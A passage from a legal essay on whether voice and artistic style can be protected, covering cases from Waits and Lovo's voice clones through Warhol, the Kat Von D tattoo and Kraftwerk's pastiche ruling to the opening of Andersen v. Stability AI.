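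On the false endorsement claim, the trial judge openly allowed the jury to consider how distinctive Waits's style was. The style was evidence of whom listeners would think they were hearing, much as Steinberg's spiky lettering was evidence of the source Columbia's artist had used. The verdict did not give Waits ownership of his style. Nothing in the decision stops another gravelly singer from recording a song full of advertising slogans, or Carter's band from playing Waits's songs in clubs. Advertisers have more reason to be careful, since they cannot be sure how close an imitation a jury will accept.

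### Cloned voices

Software can now imitate a voice, so no one has to hire an imitator like Hedwig. Paul Lehrman and Linnea Sage, two voice actors in New York, sold recordings to anonymous buyers on the freelance site Fiverr, Lehrman for $1,200 and Sage for $400. The buyers promised to use Lehrman's recordings only for research and Sage's as internal test scripts. According to the actors, both buyers worked for Lovo, a text-to-speech company. They say Lovo cloned their voices and sold the clones to subscribers as "Kyle Snow" and "Sally Coleman". The actors found out in 2023, when they heard what sounded like Lehrman narrating a podcast.

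In *Lehrman v. Lovo, Inc*, Judge Oetken (2025) had to assume that these allegations were true because Lovo had asked him to dismiss the case at the outset. He let Sage sue over Lovo's use of her actual recording in a presentation to investors. But he held that the clones' output did not infringe, since section 114(b) permits imitation by advanced technology as well as by an impersonator. He dismissed the claim over training because the actors had not explained what training involved, but let them try again.

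The comparison with an impersonator is open to question because Hedwig produced every sound herself, while Lovo allegedly built its clones from the actors' recordings. Section 114(b) exempts only recordings that consist "entirely" of independently made sounds. Oetken did not examine how the software worked because the actors had not claimed that it could reproduce their original recordings. Whether sounds generated from existing recordings count as independently made also matters for music generators such as Suno.

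Oetken also dismissed the Lanham Act claim, a type of claim that Waits had won. The imitation of Waits's voice had made people think he recommended the chips. Lehrman and Sage, however, sell their voices as a service, so Oetken compared their voices to the photographs of Babe Ruth in a baseball calendar, which were part of the product and did not indicate who had made it. He worried that a broader rule would let actors sue their "doppelgangers". Trademark law does not require intent, so a newcomer who happened to sound like Lehrman could be liable just for working. Noonan's rule avoids this problem because it covers only deliberate imitation.

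The actors did better under New York's Civil Rights Law, which forbids using a living person's voice for advertising or trade without written consent. They did not have to be famous, and giving the clones invented names did not protect Lovo. Oetken distinguished copying a whole voice from borrowing attributes such as tone or pitch, and noted that legislators had chosen "voice" as the level of generality. Learned Hand had to choose that level himself when he decided how abstractly to describe a play.

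The case has not gone to trial. The blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, which follows AI lawsuits, noted that the actors filed a new complaint in July 2025. In May 2026 Oetken paused the case because Lovo had filed for bankruptcy with estimated assets of $245,224, according to Bloomberg Law's *Voice Actors’ Suit Against Lovo Paused Amid AI Firm’s Bankruptcy* (2026).

### New laws for voices, and none for style

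Midler's rule fits some newer imitations badly. In April 2023 someone released "Heart on My Sleeve", a song with AI-generated vocals that sounded like the musicians Drake and The Weeknd. It soon had more than fifteen million views on social media. The imitation was itself the product, whereas the imitations of Midler and Waits were used to advertise cars and corn chips.

Tennessee passed the ELVIS Act in 2024. It protects everyone's voice, famous or not, and defines a voice to include a simulation that listeners can readily identify with a particular person. That definition covers imitations like Hedwig's, which Noonan found California's statute did not cover. The Act also applies to people who supply tools whose main purpose is to make unauthorised replicas.

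In July 2024 the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence Part 1* recommended a federal law against digital replicas that are hard to tell from the real thing. The law would protect everyone for at least their lifetime and would cover non-commercial uses. Only someone who knowingly distributed an unauthorised replica would be liable, so making one in private would be lawful. The Office wanted Congress to confirm that section 114(b) does not override laws on voice replicas. It called worries about a conflict "misplaced", according to the National Law Review.

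Many artists had asked the Office for protection against AI imitations of their style. The Office took their concerns seriously but did not recommend protecting style "at this time". According to the law firm blog HHR Art Law, it pointed to existing laws, including the Copyright Act, that may cover unfair or deceptive copying of a style.

On the day the Office released its report, senators introduced the NO FAKES Act, a bill to create a federal right in one's voice and likeness. They reintroduced it in April 2025. Like the Office's proposal, the bill would cover replicas of people but not artistic style. *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, an April 2026 paper by Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, still described publicity rights as the protection Americans have against unauthorised use of their likeness.

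They also wrote that only Denmark had changed its copyright law to protect people against deepfakes. The press report they cite dates from 2025, when the Danish government was still proposing the change, so it does not show that the law was in force. The proposal would let people demand the removal of realistic digital imitations of their face, body or voice, with exceptions for parody and satire. This protection would be part of copyright law, although a face is not a work that anyone has created. It would cover a person's identity and how a performer performs, but would give a painter no claim over a manner of painting.

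### A Midler for painters

Visual artists can make a good argument by analogy with singers. Some illustrators are just as recognisable, and an advertiser refused by one can hire an imitator or use an image generator. CIPPIC's *In the Style of…*, an opinion piece by a student at a Canadian technology law clinic, argues that an artist's way of depicting things looks more like expression than an idea. If copyright will not protect it, the student suggests trademark law or misappropriation of personality, a wrong similar to the one in Midler's case.

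Suppose a children's illustrator turns down a vaping company, and the company then commissions a poster in her style. If parents conclude that she endorses its products, she suffers the same kind of harm as Waits. But she may not need a new legal right. Boochever described false endorsement as covering any "uniquely distinguishing characteristic" whose misuse is likely to confuse consumers about a celebrity's approval, and a well-known illustrator could at least argue that her drawing style is such a characteristic. Some artists have brought a false endorsement claim against the image generator Midjourney, though over its use of their names.

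Many artists want a broader right to stop pictures that replace their work, even when nobody attributes those pictures to them. Replacement is also the student's main worry, because people cannot match AI's speed and low cost, and the student suggests that banning artists' styles from prompts could be in the public interest. Midler's case offers little support for such a ban, because she won no right to stop other singers from recording in her manner. Waits's own lawyer agreed at trial that style was unprotected.

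A right in style would also face a legal obstacle that a right in a voice does not, because states may not create their own equivalents of copyright. Noonan avoided this rule by reasoning that a voice is not "fixed" in the way that a work must be. His reasoning was a little strained, since Hedwig was imitating a record, but a voice does exist apart from any recording. A painter's style exists only in pictures, which copyright covers, so a court might well conclude that a state cannot protect a style that Congress left unprotected.

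Styles also pass between people more easily than voices do. The student concedes that styles are hard to define, change over an artist's life and have often spread through imitation. This is a difference of degree, since singers also learn phrasing from one another and Carter learned to sound like Waits. But most people have a recognisable voice without trying, while artists who share a style may have no manner that identifies them individually. Midler's requirement of wide fame would also exclude many working illustrators. Dropping it, as New York and Tennessee do for voices, would let many more people claim overlapping styles.

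Owning a right in a style could also hurt the artist. Oetken mentioned the explorer Jacques Cousteau, who had assigned his intellectual property to a society that later stopped his granddaughter from using his name and likeness in her own business. An artist who signed away a right in her style might have to ask permission to go on painting. The Copyright Office's plan for voices and likenesses would reduce this danger by letting people license their rights but not sell them, and a law on style could do the same.

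A narrow version of the right that covered only well-known artists, deliberate imitation in advertising, and pictures that lead buyers to think the artist took part would avoid most of these objections. It would be fair to the children's illustrator, though it would add little to the law of false endorsement. It would not help her against a customer who asks an image generator for a birthday card in her style, knowing that she did not draw it.

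## Warhol's Prince and the Miles Davis tattoo: a photograph remade in another style

Steinberg, Midler and Waits all complained that someone had imitated their style, whereas the photographer Lynn Goldsmith complained that Andy Warhol had used her portrait of the musician Prince. Warhol's pictures were in a style most people would recognise as his, but the face, the pose and much of the light and shade came from her photograph. The US Supreme Court decided her case in 2023. A similar dispute, over a tattoo of Miles Davis, has since cast doubt on the Ninth Circuit's method of comparing works.

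### One photograph, sixteen portraits

Goldsmith photographed Prince in her studio in 1981, on assignment for *Newsweek*. Three years later *Vanity Fair* paid her $400 to use one of the portraits as the reference for an illustration. The licence covered only the magazine's November 1984 issue. *Vanity Fair* hired Warhol, who made a purple silkscreen portrait, and the magazine printed it with a credit to Goldsmith. Warhol then made another thirteen silkscreen prints and two pencil drawings from her photograph without asking her.

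Warhol died in 1987, and his copyrights passed to the Andy Warhol Foundation. When Prince died in 2016, Condé Nast, which owns *Vanity Fair*, paid the foundation $10,000 to put another picture from the series, *Orange Prince*, on the cover of a commemorative magazine. Goldsmith got no money or credit. She had not known about the series until she saw that cover. She told the foundation that it had infringed her copyright, and the foundation sued her first, asking a court in New York to declare that it had not.

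The trial judge ruled for the foundation in 2019. He found that Warhol had turned a vulnerable young man into a larger-than-life icon, and that each picture was immediately recognisable as a Warhol. The Second Circuit reversed him two years later. It held that the pictures were substantially similar to the photograph and that Warhol's recognisable style was irrelevant to fair use. The judges wrote that counting the style in his favour would create a "celebrity-plagiarist privilege", because the artists with the best-known styles would have the most freedom to take other people's work.

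### The purpose of a magazine cover

The foundation asked the Supreme Court to review only the first fair use factor, the purpose and character of the use. Since a 1994 case about a rap parody of "Oh, Pretty Woman", judges applying this factor have usually asked whether the use is "transformative", meaning that it adds something new, with a further purpose or a different character. The foundation relied on the 1994 opinion's mention of new "expression, meaning, or message". It argued that Goldsmith had shown a person, while Warhol had commented on how celebrity turns people into products.

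The Court ruled for Goldsmith by seven votes to two. Congress told judges to consider the purpose of a "use", so Justice Sonia Sotomayor looked at what the foundation did with *Orange Prince* in 2016, not at what Warhol intended in 1984. The decision is therefore limited, and Englund, Kohlmann and colleagues (2023), in *Putting the “Use” Back in Fair Use*, note that it concerns one of the four fair use factors and the licensing of one print to a magazine.

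Defined this way, the foundation's purpose was much the same as Goldsmith's. She also licensed portraits of Prince to magazines for stories about him, and *People* paid her $1,000 for one just after his death. The foundation's use was also commercial, so Sotomayor wanted another reason for the copying. An artist who comments on the work he copies has such a reason, because he needs the work to make his point. Warhol's soup can paintings, for example, took a label Campbell's used to sell soup and used it to comment on consumerism. But *Orange Prince* did not comment on Goldsmith's photograph, and the foundation had no other good reason for using her picture in particular.

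Sotomayor did not accept that a new style or message was enough to excuse copying, because copyright owners also control adaptations of their work. The Copyright Act defines a derivative work to include any form in which someone has "recast, transformed, or adapted" an earlier one. A film of a novel nearly always has a look and a meaning that the book lacked, yet the studio has to pay the novelist. If new expression excused the copying, little would remain of the right to control adaptations. In a passage quoted by The New Republic, Sotomayor wrote that photographers have copyright protection "even against famous artists". She allowed judges to consider the meaning a viewer can reasonably perceive in a picture, but only as evidence of how its purpose differs from the original's.

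The Court did not decide whether Warhol was entitled to make the series, or whether a museum may show it. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote separately to stress how narrow the decision was, according to the Federalist Society. He thought the foundation might well have a good fair use argument if it showed the picture in a non-profit museum or printed it in a book about twentieth-century art.

### Kagan's magazine editor

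Justice Elena Kagan wrote a dissent, which Chief Justice John Roberts joined. She thought the majority had barely looked at what Warhol did. He cropped the black-and-white photograph until the head seemed to float, flattened the features and added a glaring orange. She complained that, on the majority's account, he might as well have been an Instagram filter. She argued that no magazine editor choosing between the photograph and the print would be indifferent, so she did not see how the two could have the same character.

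Kagan also objected that the majority had counted competition twice. Harm to the market for the original falls under the fourth factor. If judges also consider it under the first, they have no stage at which to credit an artist for what he added. She drew examples from several arts, including Francis Bacon's painting of a screaming pope, based on a portrait by Velázquez. IPWatchdog's *Dissent Says SCOTUS Ruling Against Warhol Foundation on Fair Use* (2023) quotes her prediction that the ruling "will impede new art and music and literature". According to Brooklyn Law School's summary, she worried that artists who build on existing works would be unable to afford licences or would fear being sued.

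Sotomayor replied that the world would not be poorer if the foundation had to give Goldsmith a share of its fee, since such payments encourage photographers to take pictures. That is a good answer when a publisher has already paid $10,000, but it is less helpful to an artist who is denied permission, because a copyright owner can usually refuse a license whatever the artist offers to pay. Kagan's example of the editor does not settle the matter either, because an editor would also prefer some photographs of Prince to others, even though all of them would be competing for the same cover.

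The majority's reasoning is most open to challenge in how it describes the pictures' purpose. "A portrait of Prince for a magazine story about Prince" covers both pictures, but "a comment on celebrity" covers only Warhol's. Learned Hand had the same difficulty deciding how to describe plots. Sotomayor reduced the difficulty by looking at an actual transaction, in which a magazine needed a picture of a dead musician and could have bought one from either side.

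### The trumpeter on a friend's arm

Goldsmith later filed a brief in photographer Jeffrey Sedlik's case against Katherine Von Drachenberg, the tattoo artist and television personality known as Kat Von D. According to the Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Sedlik v. Von Drachenberg* (2026), Sedlik photographed Miles Davis in 1989 against a black background, making a finger gesture that means "Shh!" Sedlik arranged Davis's fingers to suggest a series of musical notes, styled his hair, chose his clothes and jewellery, and set the lighting and camera angle.

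In 2017 Von Drachenberg offered a tattoo of Davis to a friend, Blake Farmer, who played the trumpet. She had stopped charging for tattoos five years earlier. Farmer sent her Sedlik's photograph because it was simple and most other pictures showed Davis playing his instrument. She traced the photograph on a light box, made a stencil from the tracing and transferred it to Farmer's arm. Then she did nearly all the shading freehand, with the photograph hanging beside her. Her shop advertised the tattoo on social media as "100% exactly the same as the reference".

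Sedlik sued in 2021, and the case went to trial in January 2024. Von Drachenberg testified that she had added highlights and texture to the face and changed the waves of the hair to give a sense of movement. She had also left out the black background, Davis's clothing and the tiny reflection of Sedlik in his eyes. The jurors examined the tattoo on Farmer's arm and found it not substantially similar to the photograph. They reached the same conclusion about her sketch and four of her social media posts. Four other posts showed her at work with Sedlik's whole photograph in view. She conceded that these were substantially similar, but the jury found them to be fair use.

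The verdict on the tattoo surprised the appeal judges. Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Raises Doubts About Kat Von D Tattoo Copyright Win* (2025) reported that Judge Kim Wardlaw said at the hearing, "it is the same photograph, it's on a different medium". The limits of copyright in a portrait may explain the verdict. A photographer owns only the way he selected and combined the pose, light, angle and other elements, not Davis's face or a gesture for silence. In 2018 the Ninth Circuit ruled against a photographer who had pictured Michael Jordan in mid-leap, because Nike had staged its own photograph of a similar leap, with many different details. The trial judge in Sedlik's case likewise presumed that the jurors had found only unprotected features in the tattoo. But Von Drachenberg, unlike Nike, had traced the photograph, and her tattoo reproduced the fingers, hair, shadows and viewpoint that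 Sedlik had chosen.

On 2 January 2026 three judges upheld the verdict because under Ninth Circuit precedent they could not second-guess a jury on the intrinsic test. Wardlaw and Judge Anthony Johnstone wrote that they would otherwise have found infringement, and they urged the court to abandon the test. On 9 June the chief judge, Murguia (2026), announced that a majority of the court's active judges had voted to rehear the case, and vacated the January opinion, which is therefore no longer precedent. An enlarged panel heard argument on 29 September and had not ruled by early December. Von Drachenberg's win at trial stands in the meantime.

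### How "total concept and feel" lost its content

Johnstone traced the trouble to a change in what the two tests compare. In the 1970 greeting-card case, the judges who first used the phrase "total concept and feel" meant an original combination of words, lettering and drawings. In 1977 the court built the phrase into a two-part test in a case about whether Mayor McCheese, a character in McDonald's commercials, infringed the children's show *H.R. Pufnstuf*. At the time, the extrinsic test compared the ideas in two works, and the intrinsic test compared their expression. Later judges gradually moved more elements into the extrinsic test, including theme and mood, and in 1990 the court acknowledged that it now covered every objective feature of a work's expression. That left only the juror's personal impression for the intrinsic test, which the court kept despite describing it as "virtually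 devoid of analysis".

Wardlaw thought the phrase "total concept and feel" contradicted section 102(b), which excludes concepts from copyright protection. The court told the jurors in Sedlik's case that copyright does not protect concepts, then told them to compare the works' total concept. Comparing feel is also a problem, since a work's feel may come from elements that nobody owns. Wardlaw also feared that ordinary people would hardly ever find the same feel in a photograph and a tattoo, however much an artist had copied from one to the other.

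Johnstone's main complaint was that the test works against plaintiffs. If jurors wrongly find infringement, an appeal court can filter out the unprotected elements and overturn the verdict, as it may do in a case like Katy Perry's. If jurors wrongly find no infringement, nobody can correct them, and the Ninth Circuit has never reversed such a verdict under the intrinsic test. Plaintiffs also nearly always have to pay for a trial, even when the copying is obvious.

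The film studios want to keep the test. In its *Unopposed Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2026), filed with a brief supporting neither side, the Motion Picture Association notes that its members both sue, for example over James Bond, and are sued. The studios consider the tattoo case too unusual to justify rewriting the law for films and novels, particularly since only the jurors had seen the tattoo itself. They also argue that people experience a work as a whole. Tushnet (2024) made a similar point on Von Drachenberg's side in *Brief of Amici Curiae Copyright Law Professors*, warning against dissection that "misses the forest for the trees". The studios cite a dispute over two Halloween masks of the man in the moon as an example of the test working well. One face looked youthful and carefree and the other careworn and fatherly, so the masks shared only an idea.

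That example shows that overall impressions can be useful, but not that they need a separate test, since an expert could have pointed out the lines on the older face. The tattoo case is weaker evidence against the test than the two concurring judges suggest. The jurors gave no reasons, and they may have decided that Sedlik failed the extrinsic test, as the trial judge presumed. If so, they could have reached the same verdict without any instruction about feel.

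### Style claims without the intrinsic test

Sedlik's lawyers want a single, objective comparison of elements. Law, disrupted's *Major Change in Copyright Law?* describes a proposed version in which the judge would decide before trial which elements copyright protects, and the jury would decide only whether the defendant had materially copied them.

This would leave plaintiffs with one test to pass instead of two, but claims about a copied style usually fail the extrinsic test, where the judge filters out methods, moods and stock elements. The bigger change would be in what jurors hear. The "Blurred Lines" jurors could respond to a shared groove without saying which notes Thicke and Williams had taken. Given a list of protected elements, they would have had to find those elements in the later song. Johnstone acknowledged that the present test sometimes gives plaintiffs a windfall of this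 kind.

An artist could still argue that the style of a particular picture is an original combination of choices, because courts consider selection and arrangement under the extrinsic test. But she would have to define the combination in advance and persuade a judge that it was more than a list of habits. Defendants who copy a composition into a new style would lose some protection. Von Drachenberg's shading and altered hair may have made the tattoo feel different, but they would matter little if the jury compared only the elements Sedlik had contributed.

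As a compromise, the studios suggest replacing "total concept and feel" with total "artistic effect" or "artistic impression", which would remove "concept", the word that clashes with section 102(b). But a picture's artistic effect depends heavily on its style, so jurors who followed the new wording might give style more weight than they do now, even though the change is meant to keep them to protected expression. The Motion Picture Association has a stronger argument against simply borrowing the Second Circuit's approach, since that court also refers to "total concept and feel".

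### Restyling an uploaded picture

Suppose someone uploads Sedlik's photograph to an image generator and asks for a watercolour version. Neither court considered such a tool, but much of the reasoning applies. Anyone may paint in watercolour, or in Warhol's manner, so the question is how much of the photograph remains. If the fingers, hair, shadows and viewpoint are all still there, the result is close to Von Drachenberg's tracing, and Wardlaw and Johnstone would presumably call it substantially similar. A California jury might disagree, at least while the intrinsic test survives. If the output has only a trumpeter hushing the viewer, in a new pose and a new light, the user has taken an idea, much as Nike did. Some generators let users choose how closely the output follows the upload, so the same request could copy the photograph's expression or only its idea.

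The Warhol decision makes it hard to claim fair use by arguing that the new style is a purpose in itself. A magazine that prints the watercolour with an article about Davis, to avoid paying for the photograph, is in much the same position as the Warhol Foundation. A teacher who puts the two pictures side by side to show how watercolour simplifies shadows has a better case, because the comparison needs the original. The jury in Von Drachenberg's case even excused as fair use posts that included the entire photograph. The Supreme Court had no reason to consider a person who makes the watercolour for a bedroom wall and sells nothing.

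Kagan's dissent would probably not help the user much either. She defended Warhol by describing how much he had added, and used the filter as her example of a trivial change. Someone who picks "watercolour" from a menu looks more like the person applying the filter than like Warhol, though a user who spent days reworking the result could claim to have added more.

The two cases give less guidance on other questions about generators. Warhol and Von Drachenberg each worked from one known photograph, so the source of the likeness was not in question. The source is also clear when a user uploads a photograph, but not when a picture is generated from words alone. Neither court had to divide responsibility between a user who supplies the photograph and a company that supplies the software. Copying photographs to train a model is a different use with its own purpose, which a court would have to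 judge separately. If users upload photographs they took themselves, no other photographer has a claim like Goldsmith's or Sedlik's, and an artist whose style the software imitates would have to base any claim on her own pictures.

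## Kraftwerk's two seconds: sampling and pastiche in European law

European Union law has no general defence like fair use, which the Warhol Foundation relied on. A 2001 directive sets out a closed list of exceptions, and unauthorised copying of protected material has to fit within one of them. One exception covers caricature, parody and pastiche. In ordinary usage a pastiche is a work in someone else's manner, so this exception comes closer to naming the imitation of style than anything in American copyright law does. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) did not define pastiche until April 2026, in a dispute that began in 1999 over two seconds of percussion.

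### A rhythm on a loop

The German electronic band Kraftwerk released "Metall auf Metall" in 1977. Twenty years later, Moses Pelham and a colleague took about two seconds of its rhythm, altered them slightly and looped them under "Nur mir", a hip-hop song by Sabrina Setlur. Kraftwerk's founders sued. According to IPPT's case summary *CJEU* (2026), they relied mainly on their right as producers of the recording, and on copyright in the music only as a fallback. The producer's right, which resembles the American copyright in sound recordings, protects recorded sounds whether or not they are original.

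Pelham could therefore have avoided this claim by playing the rhythm himself. Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled against him in 2008 and 2012 because it reasoned that a producer who could recreate a sound could not justify sampling it. The Federal Constitutional Court overturned those rulings in 2016 because they gave too little weight to artistic freedom, and the case then went to the CJEU.

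In 2019 the CJEU held that the producer of a recording can prevent others from using even a very short sample, unless they have made it unrecognisable to the ear. German law had long allowed "free use" of older works in new ones, but the CJEU found that rule contrary to EU law, as the law firm Heuking (2026) explains. The exception for quotation did not protect the sampling either, because a quotation has to engage with a work that the audience can identify.

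American courts disagree about short samples. In *Bridgeport Music v. Dimension Films* (2005), the Sixth Circuit required a licence for any sample of a recording, however small. But in *VMG Salsoul v. Ciccone* (2016), the Ninth Circuit allowed a 0.23-second burst of horns in Madonna's "Vogue" because an average audience would not recognise the borrowing.

Germany added an exception for caricature, parody and pastiche to its copyright act on 7 June 2021. The Higher Regional Court in Hamburg ruled in 2022 that Pelham's sample had been a lawful pastiche since that day. The same two seconds therefore infringed Kraftwerk's rights from 2002 to 2021, but not afterwards. Kraftwerk's co-founder Ralf Hütter maintains that Pelham still owes damages for the earlier period (Schwarzkopp, 2026, *BGH entscheidet pro Moses Pelham im Rechtsstreit mit Kraftwerk*).

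Hütter appealed, and in 2023 the Federal Court of Justice referred two more questions to the CJEU. The first was whether pastiche covers any artistic engagement with an earlier work or requires humour, stylistic imitation or tribute. The second was whether the borrower must have intended a pastiche.

### Two definitions of pastiche

Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou, who advises the Court before it rules, proposed a definition in 2025. He described a pastiche as an artistic creation that evokes an existing work by adopting its distinctive "aesthetic language", differs noticeably from it, and is meant to be recognised as an imitation. The reason for imitating did not matter. This definition is close to the dictionary meaning, and a knowing imitation of a Kraftwerk track would satisfy it. "Nur mir", a hip-hop song containing a Kraftwerk sample, probably would not, because the Hamburg judges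 had found that it neither imitated the style of the rhythm nor made fun of it.

The CJEU adopted a broader definition on 14 April 2026. Migliore (2026), in *From Sampling to Generative AI*, sets out four conditions that the legal scholar Andrés Guadamuz drew from the judgment:

1. the new work evokes an existing one
2. it is noticeably different from that work
3. it uses characteristic elements of that work which copyright protects
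4. it engages with that work in an artistic or creative dialogue that is recognisable as such

The ruling in FRA's *CJEU Case C-590/23 / Judgment* (2026) says this dialogue can take forms such as an "overt stylistic imitation", a tribute, or a humorous or critical response. The IPKat's *CJEU delivers pastiche-style judgment on … pastiche* (2026), a commentary by the copyright scholar Eleonora Rosati, describes the judges as substantially agreeing with Emiliou. The difference was considerable for Pelham because stylistic imitation was no longer a requirement, only an example.

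The judges required pastiche to be open, so the exception does not cover plagiarism or concealed imitation, according to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the exception for ‘pastiche’* (2026). But it is enough if a person who knows the earlier work can recognise the pastiche, and nobody has to prove what the artist intended.

Together with the 2019 ruling, this gives samplers two safe options. They can disguise a sample until nobody recognises it, or leave it recognisable and use it in a way that a knowledgeable listener would take as a response to the original. A producer who copies a recognisable drum loop merely to avoid programming one still needs a licence.

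Pelham did not clearly do much more than that. On 3 September 2026 the Federal Court of Justice ruled for him, ending the dispute over the period since 2021. The Hamburg judges had found the dialogue in how he put the rhythm into a song of another genre, slowed it and changed its metre, while leaving it recognisable as an allusion. The German record industry's association objected that if this is enough, nobody can tell which commercial samples require a licence. The objection is strong, because hip-hop producers routinely take sounds from other genres and change their speed. Pelham's lawyer, Andreas Walter, answered that secret borrowing remains unlawful, but this did not address the association's worry about borrowing that everyone can hear.

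The practical effect may be smaller than either side suggests. Wolters Kluwer's *All you need is dialogue* (2026) points out that distributors usually make musicians promise that they hold all the necessary rights. Most musicians will therefore keep buying licences, though they might be able to negotiate a better price if they have a plausible pastiche argument.

Columbia's poster for *Moscow on the Hudson* suggests how far the pastiche exception could reach. Columbia's parody defence failed in New York because the poster lacked a joke, but a European court would not require one. The poster plainly evoked Steinberg's cover while differing from it, used his buildings, and imitated his drawing in a way that anyone who knew it would recognise. Columbia would still have to show that the poster was in dialogue with the cover, which would be awkward because its art director had wanted the drawing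 mainly to make his picture look more like New York.

Columbia would also have to pass the three-step test, which the directive applies to every exception. An exception must be confined to special cases, must not interfere with the normal exploitation of a work, and must not unreasonably harm the author's interests. Selling images to advertisers is a normal way for an illustrator to earn money. The CJEU did not mention the test in its pastiche judgment, so national courts have little guidance on how strictly to apply it.

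### Needing an exception and needing none

As the IPKat commentary notes, the pastiche exception applies only to protected elements of a work, so a defendant who has taken nothing protected doesn't need it. Covertly imitating a style is therefore lawful, although the phrase "overt stylistic imitation" might seem to imply otherwise. A band that studies Kraftwerk's records, programs its own cold, mechanical rhythms and denies ever having heard of Kraftwerk may be dishonest, but it needs no exception because it has taken only a style.

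The legal concept is therefore narrower than the everyday one. A song in the general manner of 1970s electronic music is a pastiche to a critic, but no copyright judge would have to decide whether it is one. For someone working with "Metall auf Metall", the possibilities look roughly like this:

| What the producer does | Protected material in the new track | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Programs a new rhythm in Kraftwerk's manner | None | Lawful without an exception |
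| Samples the record and alters the sound beyond recognition | None that the ear can recognise | Lawful without an exception |
| Loops a recognisable sample in open dialogue with the original | Part of the recording | Lawful as pastiche |
| Loops a recognisable sample to save work | Part of the recording | Unlawful without a licence |
| Plays the same rhythm again from scratch | Possibly part of the composition | Depends on whether the rhythm is original |

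The distinction also affects who has to prove what. In the first row, Kraftwerk would have to identify something of its own in the new track and would fail. In the third row, the producer has to justify the copying and may lose if a judge hears no dialogue with the original.

Emiliou wrote, however, that style is not always an unprotected idea. Someone who closely imitates the style of a single work may borrow stylistic elements that are original, especially in combination. Sobel makes much the same argument about single pictures in American law. The CJEU did not specifically address this point. If national courts accept it, some close imitations that artists now consider themselves free to make will need the pastiche exception, and their makers will have to be open about the source.

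Kraftwerk had also accused Pelham of unfair competition, which might have given musicians another way to stop imitators. *Volltext BGH liegt vor* (Beckmann, 2026) reports that the Federal Court of Justice held that such a claim normally fails when copyright law permits the copying, because the two bodies of law would otherwise contradict each other. German unfair competition law can still apply to an imitation of style that takes nothing protected by copyright, for example if it misleads buyers about who made a product.

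### Tables, cabinets and an overall look

Four months before the pastiche judgment, the CJEU considered what counts as copying in two cases brought by furniture makers against retailers. The European Innovation Council and SMEs Executive Agency's *CJEU confirms that utilitarian objects are subject to the same originality requirements* (2025) describes the Swedish case, in which the manufacturer Asplund accused the retailer Mio of copying its "Palais Royal" dining tables. In the German case, the Swiss company USM sued konektra over the USM Haller system of shelves and sideboards.

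In *Mio and Konektra*, its joint ruling of 4 December 2025, the CJEU held that useful objects qualify for copyright on the same terms as other works. To find infringement, a court must establish that the defendant recognisably reproduced creative elements of the protected work. According to IPPT's *CJEU about the originality, concept of work and copyright infringement* (2025), it does not matter whether the two objects make the same overall visual impression.

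Two works that share only an overall look therefore do not infringe each other's copyright. A designer may make a table with the same spare elegance as Asplund's if it repeats none of Asplund's particular creative choices. According to *CJEU judgment in Mio & Konektra about copyright protection*, a summary by the law firm XLNC, belonging to the same trend or artistic movement makes no difference unless the defendant took specific original elements. A designer who arrived at the same elements independently also has a full defence. Makers can protect a product's overall impression under EU design law, for at most 25 years.

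A Californian jury, by contrast, has to consider a work's "total concept and feel". The European rule would have prevented a finding against Thicke and Williams based on a shared groove, because the court would have had to name the creative elements they took. But the rule also deprives defendants of the argument that their work feels different. A European judge who recognised Sedlik's creative choices in Kat Von D's tattoo could disregard any change in feel.

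Under *Mio and Konektra*, once a work qualifies for protection, its degree of originality does not affect how much protection it receives. This also rules out thin protection against near-exact copies only, which is all Richard Satava's glass jellyfish received in America. In Europe, Satava could have objected to any recognisable copy of his particular tendrils, though he still could not have claimed tendrils in general.

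The word "recognisable" is risky here because people also recognise artists by their style. A devoted fan might identify Kraftwerk from the sound of one drum. The test works only if judges ask whether the fan recognises a creative element of a particular piece, and disregard whether the fan can name the band. The furniture ruling left open whose recognition counts. In the pastiche case, the CJEU referred to a person familiar with the work, which Rosati suggests may help to clarify this, and Migliore agrees. Such a person is well suited to judging whether an allusion is recognisable, but is also the most likely to hear the artist in a piece that only shares the artist's style.

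One safeguard is to list the creative elements before comparing the works. The Regional Court of Düsseldorf did so when it became the first German court to apply the test to a useful object, the Fender Stratocaster guitar. Mondaq's *The Fender Stratocaster before the Regional Court of Düsseldorf* praises the court's detailed description of those elements.

### Pastiche by machine

Migliore applies the pastiche judgment to images that people made with ChatGPT in 2025 in the style of the Japanese animation company Studio Ghibli. She accepts that copyright does not protect Ghibli's style as such, but thinks some of these images may contain protected elements of the films, in which case the pastiche exception could excuse them. A family photograph redrawn with soft colours and simplified faces would ordinarily need no exception, but it probably would if the user added a character from one of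 the films.

The user's lack of artistic intention would not rule out the defence, since intention is not part of the CJEU's test. Migliore wonders whether recognisability should depend on what the person typing the prompt knows. The judgment suggests that it depends instead on whether an observer who knows the source would recognise it, even if the user does not. It is less clear whether a machine-made likeness amounts to a dialogue. The CJEU's list includes open imitation of a work's style, which favours the user, but a near-copy of a film frame that the model has memorised would hardly qualify.

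Migliore expects the three-step test to become the main limit on such images, particularly where they replace the originals in the market. European courts would then consider economic harm much as American courts do under the fourth fair use factor, but only for images that contain protected material. The pastiche exception would not settle whether a company may copy the films to train its model. EU law addresses that question mainly through a separate exception for text and data mining.

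## Andersen v. Stability AI: image generators and artists' names

In January 2023 the cartoonist Sarah Andersen and two other artists, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz, sued three companies over software that makes pictures from written descriptions. If a user types in an artist's name, the software will usually attempt a picture in that artist's style. Stability AI had released the image generator Stable Diffusion five months earlier, Midjourney ran a competing service, and DeviantArt, a website where artists post their work, offered a generator built on Stable Diffusion. The artists later added Runway, which they say helped train Stable Diffusion. The suit was the first copyright class action against image-generation companies, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), and the court has not yet decided whether the companies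 infringed.

### How a generator learns a manner

Stable Diffusion was trained on captioned images drawn from a list compiled by LAION, a German non-profit. The list gave the web addresses of billions of images, each with the text that accompanied it online. A typical caption might read "dragon above a burning castle, by Greg Rutkowski", naming a Polish fantasy painter who has since joined Andersen's lawsuit.

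In training, a program downloads the picture, compresses it and mixes in random noise, from a light grain to near-total static. The model, a network of about a billion adjustable numbers called weights, uses the noisy picture and its caption to estimate the noise that was added. The program measures the error, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it, and moves on to another picture.

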